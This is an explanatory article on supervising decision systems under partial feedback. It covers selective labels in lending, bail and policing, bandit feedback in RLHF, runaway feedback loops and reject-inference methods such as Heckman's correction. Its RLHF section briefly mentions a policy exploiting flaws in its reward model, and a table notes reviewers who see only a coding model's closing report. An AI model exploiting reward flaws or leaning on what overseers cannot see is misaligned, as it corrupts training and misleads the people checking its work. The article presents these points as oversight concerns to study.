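# Supervising AI systems when feedback covers only the actions they take

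## What does an overseer miss when outcomes appear only for some decisions?

Feedback is partial when the results of some possible actions are never observed. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant beforehand. A company that trains a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request, scores the answers the model produced but not those it could have produced instead. Partial feedback matters for supervising AI because a system's own decisions determine much of the evidence that reaches its overseers, the people who train, test and correct it.

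### A lender with 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants. It accepts 700, of whom 70 default (fail to repay). It refuses the other 300, of whom 75 would have defaulted if they had received loans. The default rate in the lender's records is 70 out of 700, or 10%. If the lender had accepted everyone, the rate would have been 145 out of 1,000, or 14.5%, but it can't calculate that because the refused applicants never had loans to repay.

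The 10% figure is correct for the people the lender accepted, but relying on it becomes a problem when somebody wants to judge the refusals or replace the rule. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that hoped software could improve its small-loan decisions. When the software predicted a default on a loan that an officer had approved, the prediction was easy to check against the repayment record. But there was no such record for applicants the software would have approved and the officers had turned down, because no loan had been made.

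For the same reason, the lender sees only one kind of mistake. It can count the 70 loans that went bad but not the 225 refused applicants who would have repaid. As D'Amour observes, the visible errors mostly hurt the lender and the invisible ones mostly hurt the applicants, so an overseer who works from the lender's books sees most of the lender's losses but almost none of the applicants'.

Some checks fail completely. Suppose a regulator asks whether the lender accepts creditworthy people from two ethnic groups at the same rate. Among accepted applicants, the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups, so the measured gap is zero however badly the lender discriminates. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. They also prove a weaker result for two other common fairness measures, which can each be zero on the accepted cases while a gap remains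 in the population.

### Notation

Write D = 1 when the lender accepted an applicant and D = 0 when it refused. D′ is what a proposed new rule would decide about the same applicant, so D = 0 with D′ = 1 marks someone whom the lender turned down and the new rule would accept. Y is the outcome under acceptance: Y = 1 if the applicant would default on a loan, Y = 0 if the applicant would repay. (Papers differ on this. D’Amour codes an approved loan as 0, and other authors use 1 for the good outcome.)

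Y has a value for all 1,000 applicants, but the lender sees it only when D = 1. Reading the vertical bar as "given", the true default rate splits into two parts:

P(Y = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y = 1 | D = 0)

0.145 = 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.25

The lender knows every number on the right except the last, the 25% default rate among the people it refused. Ignoring that number means assuming it is also 10%. Some people instead set it to zero, which can be worse. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical data in which researchers count a patient as healthy if nobody ordered the laboratory test. A lender that did the same would estimate its overall default rate at 7%.

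Giving Y a value for a refused applicant requires assuming, as D'Amour spells out, that the outcome may depend on the decision applied to the case, but not on who or what made that decision or on the decisions in other cases. A lender that doubled its lending in one small town might violate this assumption, since the new borrowers could take customers from the old ones. A missing outcome may also be either hidden, as when a patient has an illness but is never tested for it, or nonexistent, as when a refused applicant has no loan to default on. The method of Valdrighi and colleagues handles both kinds.

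### Why some missing outcomes are harder to recover than others

Whether anyone can work out the missing 25% depends on how the lender chose among applicants. The figures below, also invented, split the same 1,000 applicants into three kinds.

| Kind of applicant | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance probability | Defaults among the accepted | Would-be defaults among the refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
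| Salaried | 600 | 500 | 0.83 | 30 (6%) | 10 of 100 |
| Self-employed | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 40 (20%) | 30 of 100 |
| Past bankruptcy | 100 | 0 | 0 | none to observe | 35 of 100 |

The acceptance probability, which statisticians call the propensity, is the chance that the decision-maker accepts a given case. It is written P(D = 1 | X), where X stands for the recorded facts about an applicant. For a self-employed applicant in this example, it is two in three. The chance may come from a deliberate lottery or from some loan officers being more generous than others. A policy is a rule that assigns such probabilities to actions. This includes a rule with a fixed cut-off, where every probability is 0 or 1.

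Overlap means that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) require each decision to have at least some fixed probability above zero for every combination of recorded facts that occurs in the population. The bankrupt applicants violate this condition. The lender has never accepted one, so it can estimate their default rate only from the behaviour of other kinds of people. Sharp cut-offs routinely produce such gaps. Chang and Wiens call them "holes" in the training data, and their method, built for selectively tested patients, cannot learn anything where the chance of a test is zero.

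Unrecorded information is any fact that influenced the decision and bears on the outcome but is missing from the data. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge's impression of a defendant's demeanour. Among the salaried applicants, 6% of those accepted defaulted, and 10% of those refused would have. The two groups look alike in the data, but the officers met the applicants and noticed something they never wrote down. An analyst who applied the observed default rates, 6% for salaried and 20% for self-employed applicants, to those refused would predict 26 defaults, when the true number is 40.

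The records would look the same whether the true number was 26 or 40. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) calls this an identification problem because several answers fit the observable data equally well. Choosing among them requires an outside assumption or an outside source of variation, such as the nearly random assignment of judges to bail cases in New York City.

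### Kinds of partial feedback

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the lender's problem its usual name. Selective labels are outcome data that exist only for cases an earlier decision-maker accepted. The paper's example was bail, where a defendant can fail to appear in court only if the judge released them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) points out that hiring has the same structure, since an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires.

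"Selective labels" describes a data set produced by one-sided feedback, which arrives after one decision (accept) and never after the other (refuse). Computer scientists also call one-sided feedback apple tasting. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version in which a learner meets a series of apples and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner also picks which apple to consider next, as a company does when it reads a pile of applications and decides whom to interview.

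| Kind of feedback | What comes back | Who controls the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The right answer, after every decision | Nobody; the answer arrives whatever the system does | A language model learning to predict the next word of an existing text |
| One-sided | The outcome after "accept", nothing after "refuse" | The decision-maker, by accepting | A lender; a bail judge; a spam filter whose users rarely check the mail it blocks |
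| Bandit | A score for the action taken, none for the alternatives | The system, by choosing an action | A language model that receives a score for the answer it gave |
| Partial view | A judgement based on part of what happened | The system's conduct and the design of the record | A reviewer who reads a coding model's closing report and not the commands it ran |

Bandit feedback is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler who pulls one lever learns what that lever paid, but not what the others would have paid. *OLIVIA* (2026), a paper on decision-making by language-model agents, gives the standard formal version, in which the learner sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward "for that action alone".

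Wei allows that a lender's decision can be written as a bandit problem with two levers. But unlike a gambler, who learns something from every pull, the lender observes nothing after a refusal. It knows that refusing earns it nothing, but it never finds out whether refusing was a mistake. Partial monitoring, a more general theory, starts from a table that specifies what the player observes after each action. Raman and colleagues treat apple tasting as a special case of it.

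### How human judgements train a language model

Developers shape how a language model answers partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that actions that earned high scores become more likely. Before they apply RLHF, developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of good answers until it responds usably to requests.

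1. **Sample answers.** The developers give the model a prompt, such as a question, and draw two or more answers. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so repeated draws differ. This assignment of probabilities is the model's policy.
2. **Collect preferences.** A person compares the answers and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, take an example from a public data set. To a question about who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human judge preferred that.
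3. **Train a reward model.** This is a second model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The developers fit it so that preferred answers get higher numbers, usually by assuming that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores then mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Only differences between scores matter: adding ten points to every answer would change none of the predictions.
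4. **Train the policy.** The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, since a policy that drifts far can exploit flaws in the reward model.

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and about 31,000 for the last training step (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Leading models now go through many rounds of training. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, developers often replace the reward model with that check.

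Feedback is partial at two points in this recipe. First, people judge only the answers sampled for them to compare. A reward model replaces their judgment everywhere else, and it gives a score to any text, including text unlike anything a person has judged. Second, in the last step, only the answers that the current policy writes receive scores. This is bandit feedback. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) makes the correspondence explicit for tasks with checkable answers, with the prompt as the context and sampling one answer as pulling one lever.

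Developers have an advantage over the lender because they can draw fifty answers to one prompt and score them all, whereas the lender cannot both accept and refuse the same applicant. But fifty draws will almost certainly miss an answer with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, however good or dangerous it is. In practice, the developer gets no feedback on such an answer, just as the lender gets none on the bankrupt applicants.

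### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting more data under the same rule makes the lender's estimate more precise but does not remove its bias. Suppose the lender grows a hundredfold and accepts 70,000 of 100,000 applicants by the same rule. Its recorded default rate stays at 10%, while the usual 95% margin of error shrinks from about 2.2 percentage points with 700 loans to about 0.2. The recorded rate is still 4.5 points away from the true rate for its applicants.

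The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that accounts for this. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applies it to election polling. The error of an average equals the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the sample covers, σ is the spread of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome. For the lender, f is 0.7, σ is about 0.35, and ρ is about −0.195. The correlation is negative because people who would default are less likely to get a loan. The product is −0.045, the gap between 10% and 14.5%. The formula does not include the number of applicants, and a hundred times as many applicants under the same rule would not change f, σ or ρ.

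The same identity shows that the lender's 700 biased records give about as accurate an estimate of the default rate among all applicants as 60 outcomes from applicants picked at random. The same is true of the 70,000 records.

Chooi's starker example is the Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 American adults around the 2024 presidential election, choosing them to resemble the adult population. Trump voters were slightly less likely to take part, and the correlation between voting for him and responding was only about −0.004. Yet for estimating Trump's share of the vote, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were about as useful as 19 chosen at random, and the 88 in Wyoming about as useful as 17. Meng describes the effect as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports the same pattern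 in two very large surveys, which overestimated the vaccination rate by more than ten percentage points, though it adds that small surveys can be just as wrong. The pollsters could correct their estimates afterwards with weights based on the election result, but a lender never finds out how many of its refused applicants would have repaid.

Even unlimited data would not correct the errors that selective feedback can cause. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) construct a population in which every applicant would repay, and a simple model that can either accept everyone or refuse one type of applicant, which makes up 90% of the population. A model trained on everybody's outcomes accepts everyone. If the lender instead starts by refusing the large group and retrains on the people it accepted, it sees only successes, all from the small group,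 and the model moves as far from the right setting as its range allows. This happens without sampling error or any change in the population. Retraining can also compound such errors from one round to the next, and in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) a learner drifted into a similar trap even though its training replayed historical data.

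## How does a model go wrong when it learns from its own decisions?

A lender's records show which loans it was wrong to make but not which it was wrong to refuse, so only the first kind of mistake can correct the next version of its lending rule. If the lender overestimates how likely a group is to repay, the error therefore tends to correct itself, but an underestimate can last indefinitely.

*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) models employers who are unsure how productive one group of workers is. Employers with good early experiences hire more of the group and learn its true productivity. Those with bad early experiences hire fewer, learn less and keep their low opinion. An experimental labour market supported the model's main predictions. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) found the same pattern in the records of a large American retailer. Managers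 who had bad early experiences with Black hires later hired substantially fewer Black workers, and the decline persisted.

### Permanent exclusion after early bad luck

Suppose a lender tries out each new group of borrowers with five loans and shuts out any group with two or more defaults. One group has a true default rate of 10%, low enough to be profitable. The chance of no defaults in five loans is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 32.8%. That leaves about an 8% chance of two or more. A lender that tried a hundred such groups would permanently shut out about eight of them. Its files would show a default rate of at least 40% for each of the eight, and it would make no more loans to them that could correct the estimate.

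A group with a true default rate of 30% has a 53% chance of passing the same trial. But if it passes, the lender keeps lending to it and soon sees the defaults accumulate.

A longer trial helps if the cut-off stays well above the true default rate. With 20 loans and exclusion at eight defaults, which is still 40%, the good group's risk of exclusion falls to about 1 in 2,400. If the lender uses the larger sample to justify a stricter cut-off of four defaults in 20, the risk rises to 13%.

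A greedy learner always takes the action that looks best so far. In the textbook example, a gambler tries two slot machines once each, and the better machine pays nothing while the worse one pays out. The gambler then plays the worse machine forever, because its average payout can never fall to zero, which is the better machine's average. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures remain fairly likely even when the learner starts with many tries of each machine. Language models can lose good but rare answers in a similar way when training scores only the answers they sample.

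Permanently shutting out a group can even be the most profitable policy. Wei derived the best policy for a lender that does not know the repayment rate of a single group. If the lender values money now above money later, it should lend to everyone in the group until the group's repayment record falls below a threshold, then stop permanently. The threshold is lenient at first, when the lender learns a lot from each loan, and gets stricter as outcomes accumulate. A creditworthy group can therefore lose access to credit permanently even if the lender reasons correctly. However, a lender that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should never stop lending entirely.

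### Cut-offs retrained on their own records

A lender that accepts only people above a certain credit score gets no repayment data on anyone below it. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank in this position, using American credit-score data. The bank makes money if at least 70% of its loans are repaid, but it does not know which scores meet that standard. It begins with a cautious cut-off, records who repays, fits a logistic regression (a standard model that turns a score into a probability), and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. Starting cut-offs of 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, led to nearly useless lending rules. The model fitted a curve to the high scorers and extended it to everyone else, for whom it was wrong. A shortage of data was not the cause, since the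 simulation drew 10,000 scores for each cut-off.

They also proved that repeated retraining cannot correct a rule that starts out too strict if each new rule refuses everyone the previous one refused. Some common training methods produce such rules because they change a decision only in response to errors in their data, and there are no errors if every accepted applicant repays as predicted. Methods that extrapolate below the cut-off can correct the rule, as the simulated bank did from some of its more lenient starting points. Kilbertus and colleagues propose exploration, which means taking some actions partly to learn their results. In lending, this means giving every kind of applicant some chance of a loan.

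### Estimates that drift downwards

Some decisions hide only part of the outcome. A cloud company sets aside computing capacity for an AI service, and if customers want more than that, the company sees that it ran out but not how much they wanted. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* analyses a learner that estimates average demand from a mixture of old, complete records and recent ones, leaving out the periods when capacity ran out. The learner is then aiming at

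(1 − ρ) E[D] + ρ E[D | D ≤ A]

In that paper, D is demand, A is the chosen capacity, and ρ is the weight on recent records. E[D] is average demand, and E[D | D ≤ A] is average demand in the periods when capacity was sufficient. If capacity sometimes runs out, the second average is lower than the first, so the target is too low.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, which makes the true average 50. With capacity A, the average demand in the periods the company can see is A/2. If recent records get half the weight (ρ = 0.5), the next level is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × A/2, or 25 + A/4. A company that starts at the correct average of 50 moves to 37.5, then to 34.4, and settles near 33.3. At that level, capacity runs out two-thirds of the time instead of half. The old records stop the fall. Without them (ρ = 1), each level would be half the one before, and capacity would shrink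 towards zero. With a tenth of the weight on recent records, capacity would settle at 47.4.

A shortage at least shows that demand was above A, whereas a lender learns nothing from refusing a loan. The paper's remedy uses this information by estimating the unmet demand from a bell curve after each shortage and penalising the system based on that estimate, with heavier penalties the longer the shortages continue. In simulations that replayed demand from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, removing this penalty increased the average error in capacity by 55% to 115%. However, the correction depends on the bell curve, which is a questionable fit for the sudden spikes in some of those workloads.

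### When people respond to the model

So far the model's decisions haven't changed the population. In performative prediction, publishing a model changes the population it makes predictions about. For example, applicants adjust to a lender's criteria, or a loan helps someone build a better credit record. Developers usually deal with this by retraining on the latest data. Earlier theory established that if people respond mildly enough, retraining converges to a stable point, which is a model that best fits the population it produces. But this result assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcomes.

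Valdrighi and colleagues, in their paper on performative prediction, drop that assumption. In their setting, the published model changes the applicants and determines whose outcomes are observed. Retraining only on accepted applicants can then lead to the wrong setting for the model, as it did in their example of a population where everyone would repay. The model would stay there, because every new batch of accepted applicants brings the same successes. An overseer therefore can't conclude that a model is right just because it has stopped changing.

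Their alternative trains on real outcomes for accepted applicants and also uses refused applicants, whose recorded facts the lender still has. For each refused applicant, it works out a range for the chance of default and trains against a slightly pessimistic version of the worst case in that range. The ranges come from an assumption about how quickly risk can change between similar people. Suppose that applicants just above the cut-off default 20% of the time, and that risk changes by at most two percentage points for each point of credit score. Someone five points lower must then have a default risk between 10% and 30%.

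Valdrighi and colleagues proved that this method keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable point, and that the bound tightens as the ranges narrow. They did not prove that the model converges. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants and 400 rounds of retraining, it performed about as well as a lender who saw every outcome, and it ended closer to the stable point than any of the other methods tested. Giving one of those methods the accepted cases from earlier rounds as well made almost no difference.

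The difficulty is knowing how quickly risk changes. Under a fixed cut-off, records of accepted applicants cannot show this for people below it. The paper suggests asking experts or accepting a small number of applicants at random. In its test, 2,000 random acceptances gave an estimate nearly twice the true value. The overestimate was a safe error and barely affected the lender's losses, though the model ended further from the stable point. The stable point may be far from the best available model, since it is only the best fit to the population it produces.

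### Patrols that follow their own records

Police officers discover crime in the places they patrol, so a department that uses those discoveries to decide where to patrol next has a feedback loop much like the lender's. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the officer goes, and the ball returns to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. The aim is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

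If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the split of patrols settles at a random value, and the odds of each value depend only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the second neighbourhood's share of patrols approaches 100%, although its fair share is about 52%. The balls grow like money in two savings accounts paying 10% and 11% interest, where the second account eventually holds almost all the money.

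With rates this close, though, the number of recorded crimes would have to grow more than ten-billion-fold for the split to move from even to 90:10. The loop runs faster when the gap is wider and the system forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods using estimates of drug use, with each record having a 1% chance of expiring every day. The busier neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving nearly all of them.

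Residents' crime reports reduce the effect because they also come from places without patrols. If reports and discoveries are accurate and weighted equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols. That error is much smaller, but the result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate.

The proposed correction discards recorded crimes in proportion to how often patrols visit. Suppose officers spend 90 days in one neighbourhood and 10 in another, and find a crime on one day in ten in both. They record nine crimes in the first and one in the second. Discarding 90% of the first set and 10% of the second leaves an average of 0.9 from each, which matches the equal crime rates. Ensign and colleagues applied this filter to the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. Across 300 simulated runs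 of a year each, the unfiltered program's patrol shares varied widely from run to run, while the filtered version's stayed around the right split, with a good deal of noise.

The filter works only while both neighbourhoods have some chance of a patrol. It also requires that officers who visit a neighbourhood find crime at its true rate. According to the paper, the correction may fail if officers look harder in one place than another.

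### Whether a model inherits past bias or reverses it

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that selective labels can cause a model trained on the decisions of prejudiced officials to reverse their prejudice, although people often assume the model will copy it. In their example, police officers search pedestrians for contraband such as drugs or weapons, and need less suspicion to search a Black pedestrian than a white one. The officers also notice behaviour that is never recorded in the data.

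Take 100 Black pedestrians who look identical in the records (the numbers are invented). Twenty of them seem nervous, and 30% of those carry contraband. Of the 80 who seem calm, 5% do. The true rate for the whole group is therefore 10%. An unbiased officer searches only the nervous ones, while a very biased officer searches all 100. The results depend on what the developers train the model to predict:

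| What the model predicts | Trained on the unbiased officer's data | Trained on the biased officer's data | Effect of bias on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using searched people only | 30% | 10% | Reversed |
| Whether the officer searches | 20% | 100% | Inherited |
| Contraband found, counting unsearched people as carrying none | 6% | 10% | Inherited |

In the first row, the unbiased officer's records contain only nervous people, so the model overestimates the risk for everybody else. The biased officer's indiscriminate searches remove that distortion. The same logic applies to hiring and lending. A prejudiced lender accepts only the most impressive Black applicants, judging them partly on qualities that nobody records. These applicants repay unusually well, so the model becomes too optimistic about Black applicants in general.

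Rambachan and Roth tested the argument on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They used only stops that led to a search, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information missing from the model's data. To simulate bias, they created data sets in which the results of some searches were deleted, as if those searches had never happened. Each data set kept half of the searches, but the share involving Black pedestrians ranged from 80% to 95%. As the simulated bias increased, a model trained to predict contraband among searched people placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two targets placed more there.

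This does not make the first model fair. The theorem compares more and less biased officers, and even the less biased ones may produce a model that treats Black pedestrians badly. The theorem assumes that officers record contraband honestly and that the model can use race or reconstruct it from other facts. If either assumption fails, the effect can go in either direction. The officials must also select at least some people of each kind. If a lender refuses every member of a group, it has no unusually good borrowers from that group to learn from, so the group remains shut out.

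### When the loop does no lasting harm

A greedy learner does not always get stuck. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) proved an exact condition for when it recovers, in problems with a finite set of possible explanations. The learner recovers from any starting data if knowing the true payoff of each inferior action would be enough to establish that it is inferior. For example, if a gambler knows that two slot machines' chances of paying out add up to 100%, playing the one that pays 40% of the time eventually reveals that the other pays 60%. When the condition fails, there are some starting data from which the learner may repeat an inferior action forever, though the chance may be tiny.

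A lender considering a single group fails this test. The lender knows that refusing earns nothing, but can't tell from that whether lending would earn more. The lender does better when applicants vary widely and a simple formula connects their recorded facts to their risk, because the results of loans to some applicants then help predict the risk of others. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy learning can succeed when the formula is linear and the cases are sufficiently diverse. Greedy learning fails for almost all problems when the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar outcomes.

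These results also require the true formula to be among those the learner considers. Kilbertus and colleagues' simulated bank used a simple formula and had plenty of applicants, but the formula did not quite match how people repaid, and starting with a strict cut-off was enough to make its learning fail.

Having many good options also helps. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that greedy learning beat leading exploration methods in problems with many options and little time. An employer with hundreds of suitable candidates can wrongly dismiss several and still hire well. This is a success by the usual measure, which includes the employer's losses but not those of the wrongly dismissed candidates.

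## Can the missing outcomes be filled in from the cases that were seen?

Lenders have long tried to work out whether refused applicants would have repaid, which they call reject inference. Every method applies a pattern seen in accepted applicants to refused ones, so a lender using it needs a reason to think the pattern holds for them too.

### The usual procedures

The table applies four common procedures to the lender from the first section, which refused 100 salaried and 100 self-employed applicants. Of these 200 people, 40 would have defaulted.

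| Procedure | What the lender does | Predicted defaults (truth: 40) | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Fits a model to accepted applicants and applies it to refused ones | 26 | People with the same recorded facts default equally often, whether accepted or refused |
| Reweighting | Divides each accepted applicant by their acceptance probability, so that they also stand for similar people it refused | 26 | The same, and every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance |
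| Hard cut-off | Labels refused applicants as defaulters if their predicted risk exceeds a threshold, here 10% | 100 | Everyone above the threshold defaults and everyone below it repays |
| Parcelling | Groups refused applicants by predicted risk and assigns each group a chosen default rate, here 1.5 times the rate among accepted applicants | 39 | The multiplier is right |

Parcelling comes close here only because the multiplier was chosen with the answer already known. A multiplier of 3 would have given 78 defaults, which fits the lender's records equally well. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when acceptance depends on the outcome itself, reject inference rests entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

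Extrapolation and reweighting agree in this example because each kind of applicant has its own default rate. They differ when the lender fits a formula, such as a straight line linking income to risk. Reweighting only adds noise if the formula is right, but if the formula is wrong, reweighting makes it fit best for the accepted people who most resemble the refused ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) found that extrapolation could produce smaller disparities between groups than reweighting.

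Agreement between a model and past decisions does not confirm that either is right. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, scored refused applicants with the existing model and found none in the low-risk category. It took this as evidence that the refusals reflected genuine risk and that the scorecard would extend to new kinds of applicants. But the result shows only that the model and the lender responded to similar facts, and it would be the same if both were wrong about the refused businesses.

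### Tests on applicants a lender would normally refuse

A proper test needs outcomes for people the lender would usually reject. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) had such data because a British lender occasionally accepted almost everyone. To imitate a strict lender, Banasik and Crook built a scoring rule from 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to rank 9,668 English and Welsh ones, and treated only the top fifth as accepted. About 11% of the top fifth were bad payers, compared with 55% of the bottom fifth.

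A model trained on the top fifth classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, and one trained on everybody classified 73.7% correctly, so reject inference could gain at most 3.5 percentage points. (Predicting that everyone would repay scored 66.6%.) Reweighting lowered accuracy by one point, to 69.2%. A version of Heckman's correction, explained below, scored 69.8%, slightly worse than the same kind of model without it. If the lender had known what share of all applicants would repay, and had set its cut-off to match, the uncorrected model would have reached 72.6%, which is better than either method achieved.

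Reweighting failed because only 167 accepted applicants had the low acceptance probabilities typical of refused ones, and those 167 had to represent 5,157 people. They were also unrepresentative, since Banasik and Crook's figures imply that about 10% of them were bad payers, compared with 39% of the people the simulated lender refused.

The experiment is a weaker test of how well these methods work when loan officers act on hunches, because its acceptance rule used only recorded facts. It also found room for improvement only by simulating a strict lender. The real lender normally accepted two-thirds of applicants, nearly 30% of whom were bad payers, and models trained on those accepted predicted repayment for all applicants as well as models trained on everyone.

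*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested newer methods on small loans in Spain. The data covered 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applications, plus 1,967 that the lender had approved at random. The paper's own method sets aside the refused applicants who least resemble the accepted ones, because guesses about them are unreliable. It also sets aside those who most resemble the accepted ones, because they add little information. A simple model then labels the clearest cases among the rest, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The cycle repeats until the estimated performance stops improving.

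This method outperformed the alternatives, but the paper still concludes that reject inference has only "modest potential". Improving how models are evaluated looked more promising. Kozodoi and colleagues assigned refused applicants random outcomes, using probabilities from earlier credit scores, and averaged a model's performance over many such draws. Using these estimates to decide how many applicants to accept would have raised profits by about 8%. This approach still depends on the earlier scores being roughly accurate for refused applicants.

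In the random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted normally. Selection cannot explain the whole gap, because even if every refused applicant had fallen behind, the rate across accepted and refused applicants together would have been only 58%. The random sample must also have differed in some other way, perhaps in when the lender made the loans.

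Sometimes a lender can look up how refused applicants handled debts elsewhere. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) followed people who had applied for American mortgages and checked whether they fell behind on any other debt within 24 months. These records existed for nearly all the refused applicants. They replace a guess with an observation, although someone who misses a credit card payment might still have paid the mortgage. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that some lenders cannot realistically buy such records.

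### Heckman's correction

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate the effect of unrecorded information instead of assuming that there is none. Take the amount a lender loses on each loan as the outcome. The method uses two equations:

accept (D = 1) if a + u > 0

loss = b + v

Here a and b are scores calculated from an applicant's recorded facts. The term u covers everything unrecorded that makes the lender more willing to accept, and v covers everything unrecorded that increases the loss. If loan officers notice real signs of trouble, u and v move in opposite directions.

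1. **Model acceptance.** The analyst fits the first equation to all applicants, accepted and refused, which gives each of them an acceptance probability.
2. **Estimate what the officers must have seen.** For each accepted applicant, the analyst calculates the average u among people accepted with that probability. If u follows a standard bell curve, this average is λ = φ(a) / Φ(a), the height of the curve at a divided by the area to its left. It is about 0.2 for someone with a 90% chance of acceptance and 1.8 for someone with a 10% chance. A person accepted against the odds probably made a very good impression.
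3. **Model the losses.** The analyst fits the second equation to accepted applicants, with λ as an extra variable. Its coefficient measures how strongly the unrecorded influences on acceptance and on losses move together.
4. **Predict for everyone.** The analyst then uses b alone, without λ, to predict the average loss for any kind of applicant.

For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, the equivalent is a bivariate probit, a pair of linked equations. Banasik and Crook tested this method and found almost no correlation between the unrecorded influences in their two equations, so the method had little to correct.

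The weak point is in the third step. If the same recorded facts determine both acceptance and losses, λ is a nonlinear function of facts already in the equation. The effect of selection can then be separated from the effect of those facts only by relying on the exact shape of the bell curve. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, describe the basic model as "only weakly identified".

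A variable that affects acceptance but not the outcome solves much of this problem. Suppose a bank branch accepts 80% of a certain kind of applicant early in the month but only 40% late in the month, when its budget runs low. The same sorts of people apply throughout, and anyone it accepts late it would also have accepted early. If 8% of the early borrowers default and 5% of the late ones, the default rate among people who get loans only when money is plentiful must be

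(0.8 × 8% − 0.4 × 5%) / 0.4 = 11%

Comparing the times of the month when the branch lends more and less freely shows how well its officers sort applicants who look alike on paper. Randomly assigning cases to stricter and more lenient officers can show this too. But 20% of these applicants don't get a loan at any time of the month, and for them the method still relies on the assumption of a bell curve.

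Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, drop the assumption that the unrecorded influences follow a bell curve and allow the number of recorded facts to grow with the sample. They first estimate the acceptance equation. Then they compare accepted cases with similar acceptance scores and similar predicted outcomes, and use the differences to adjust the weight on each fact. The unrecorded influences must still be independent of the recorded facts. A variable that affects acceptance but not the outcome also becomes more important, because the bell curve's shape can no longer substitute for one.

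### Why careful lenders leave nothing to work with

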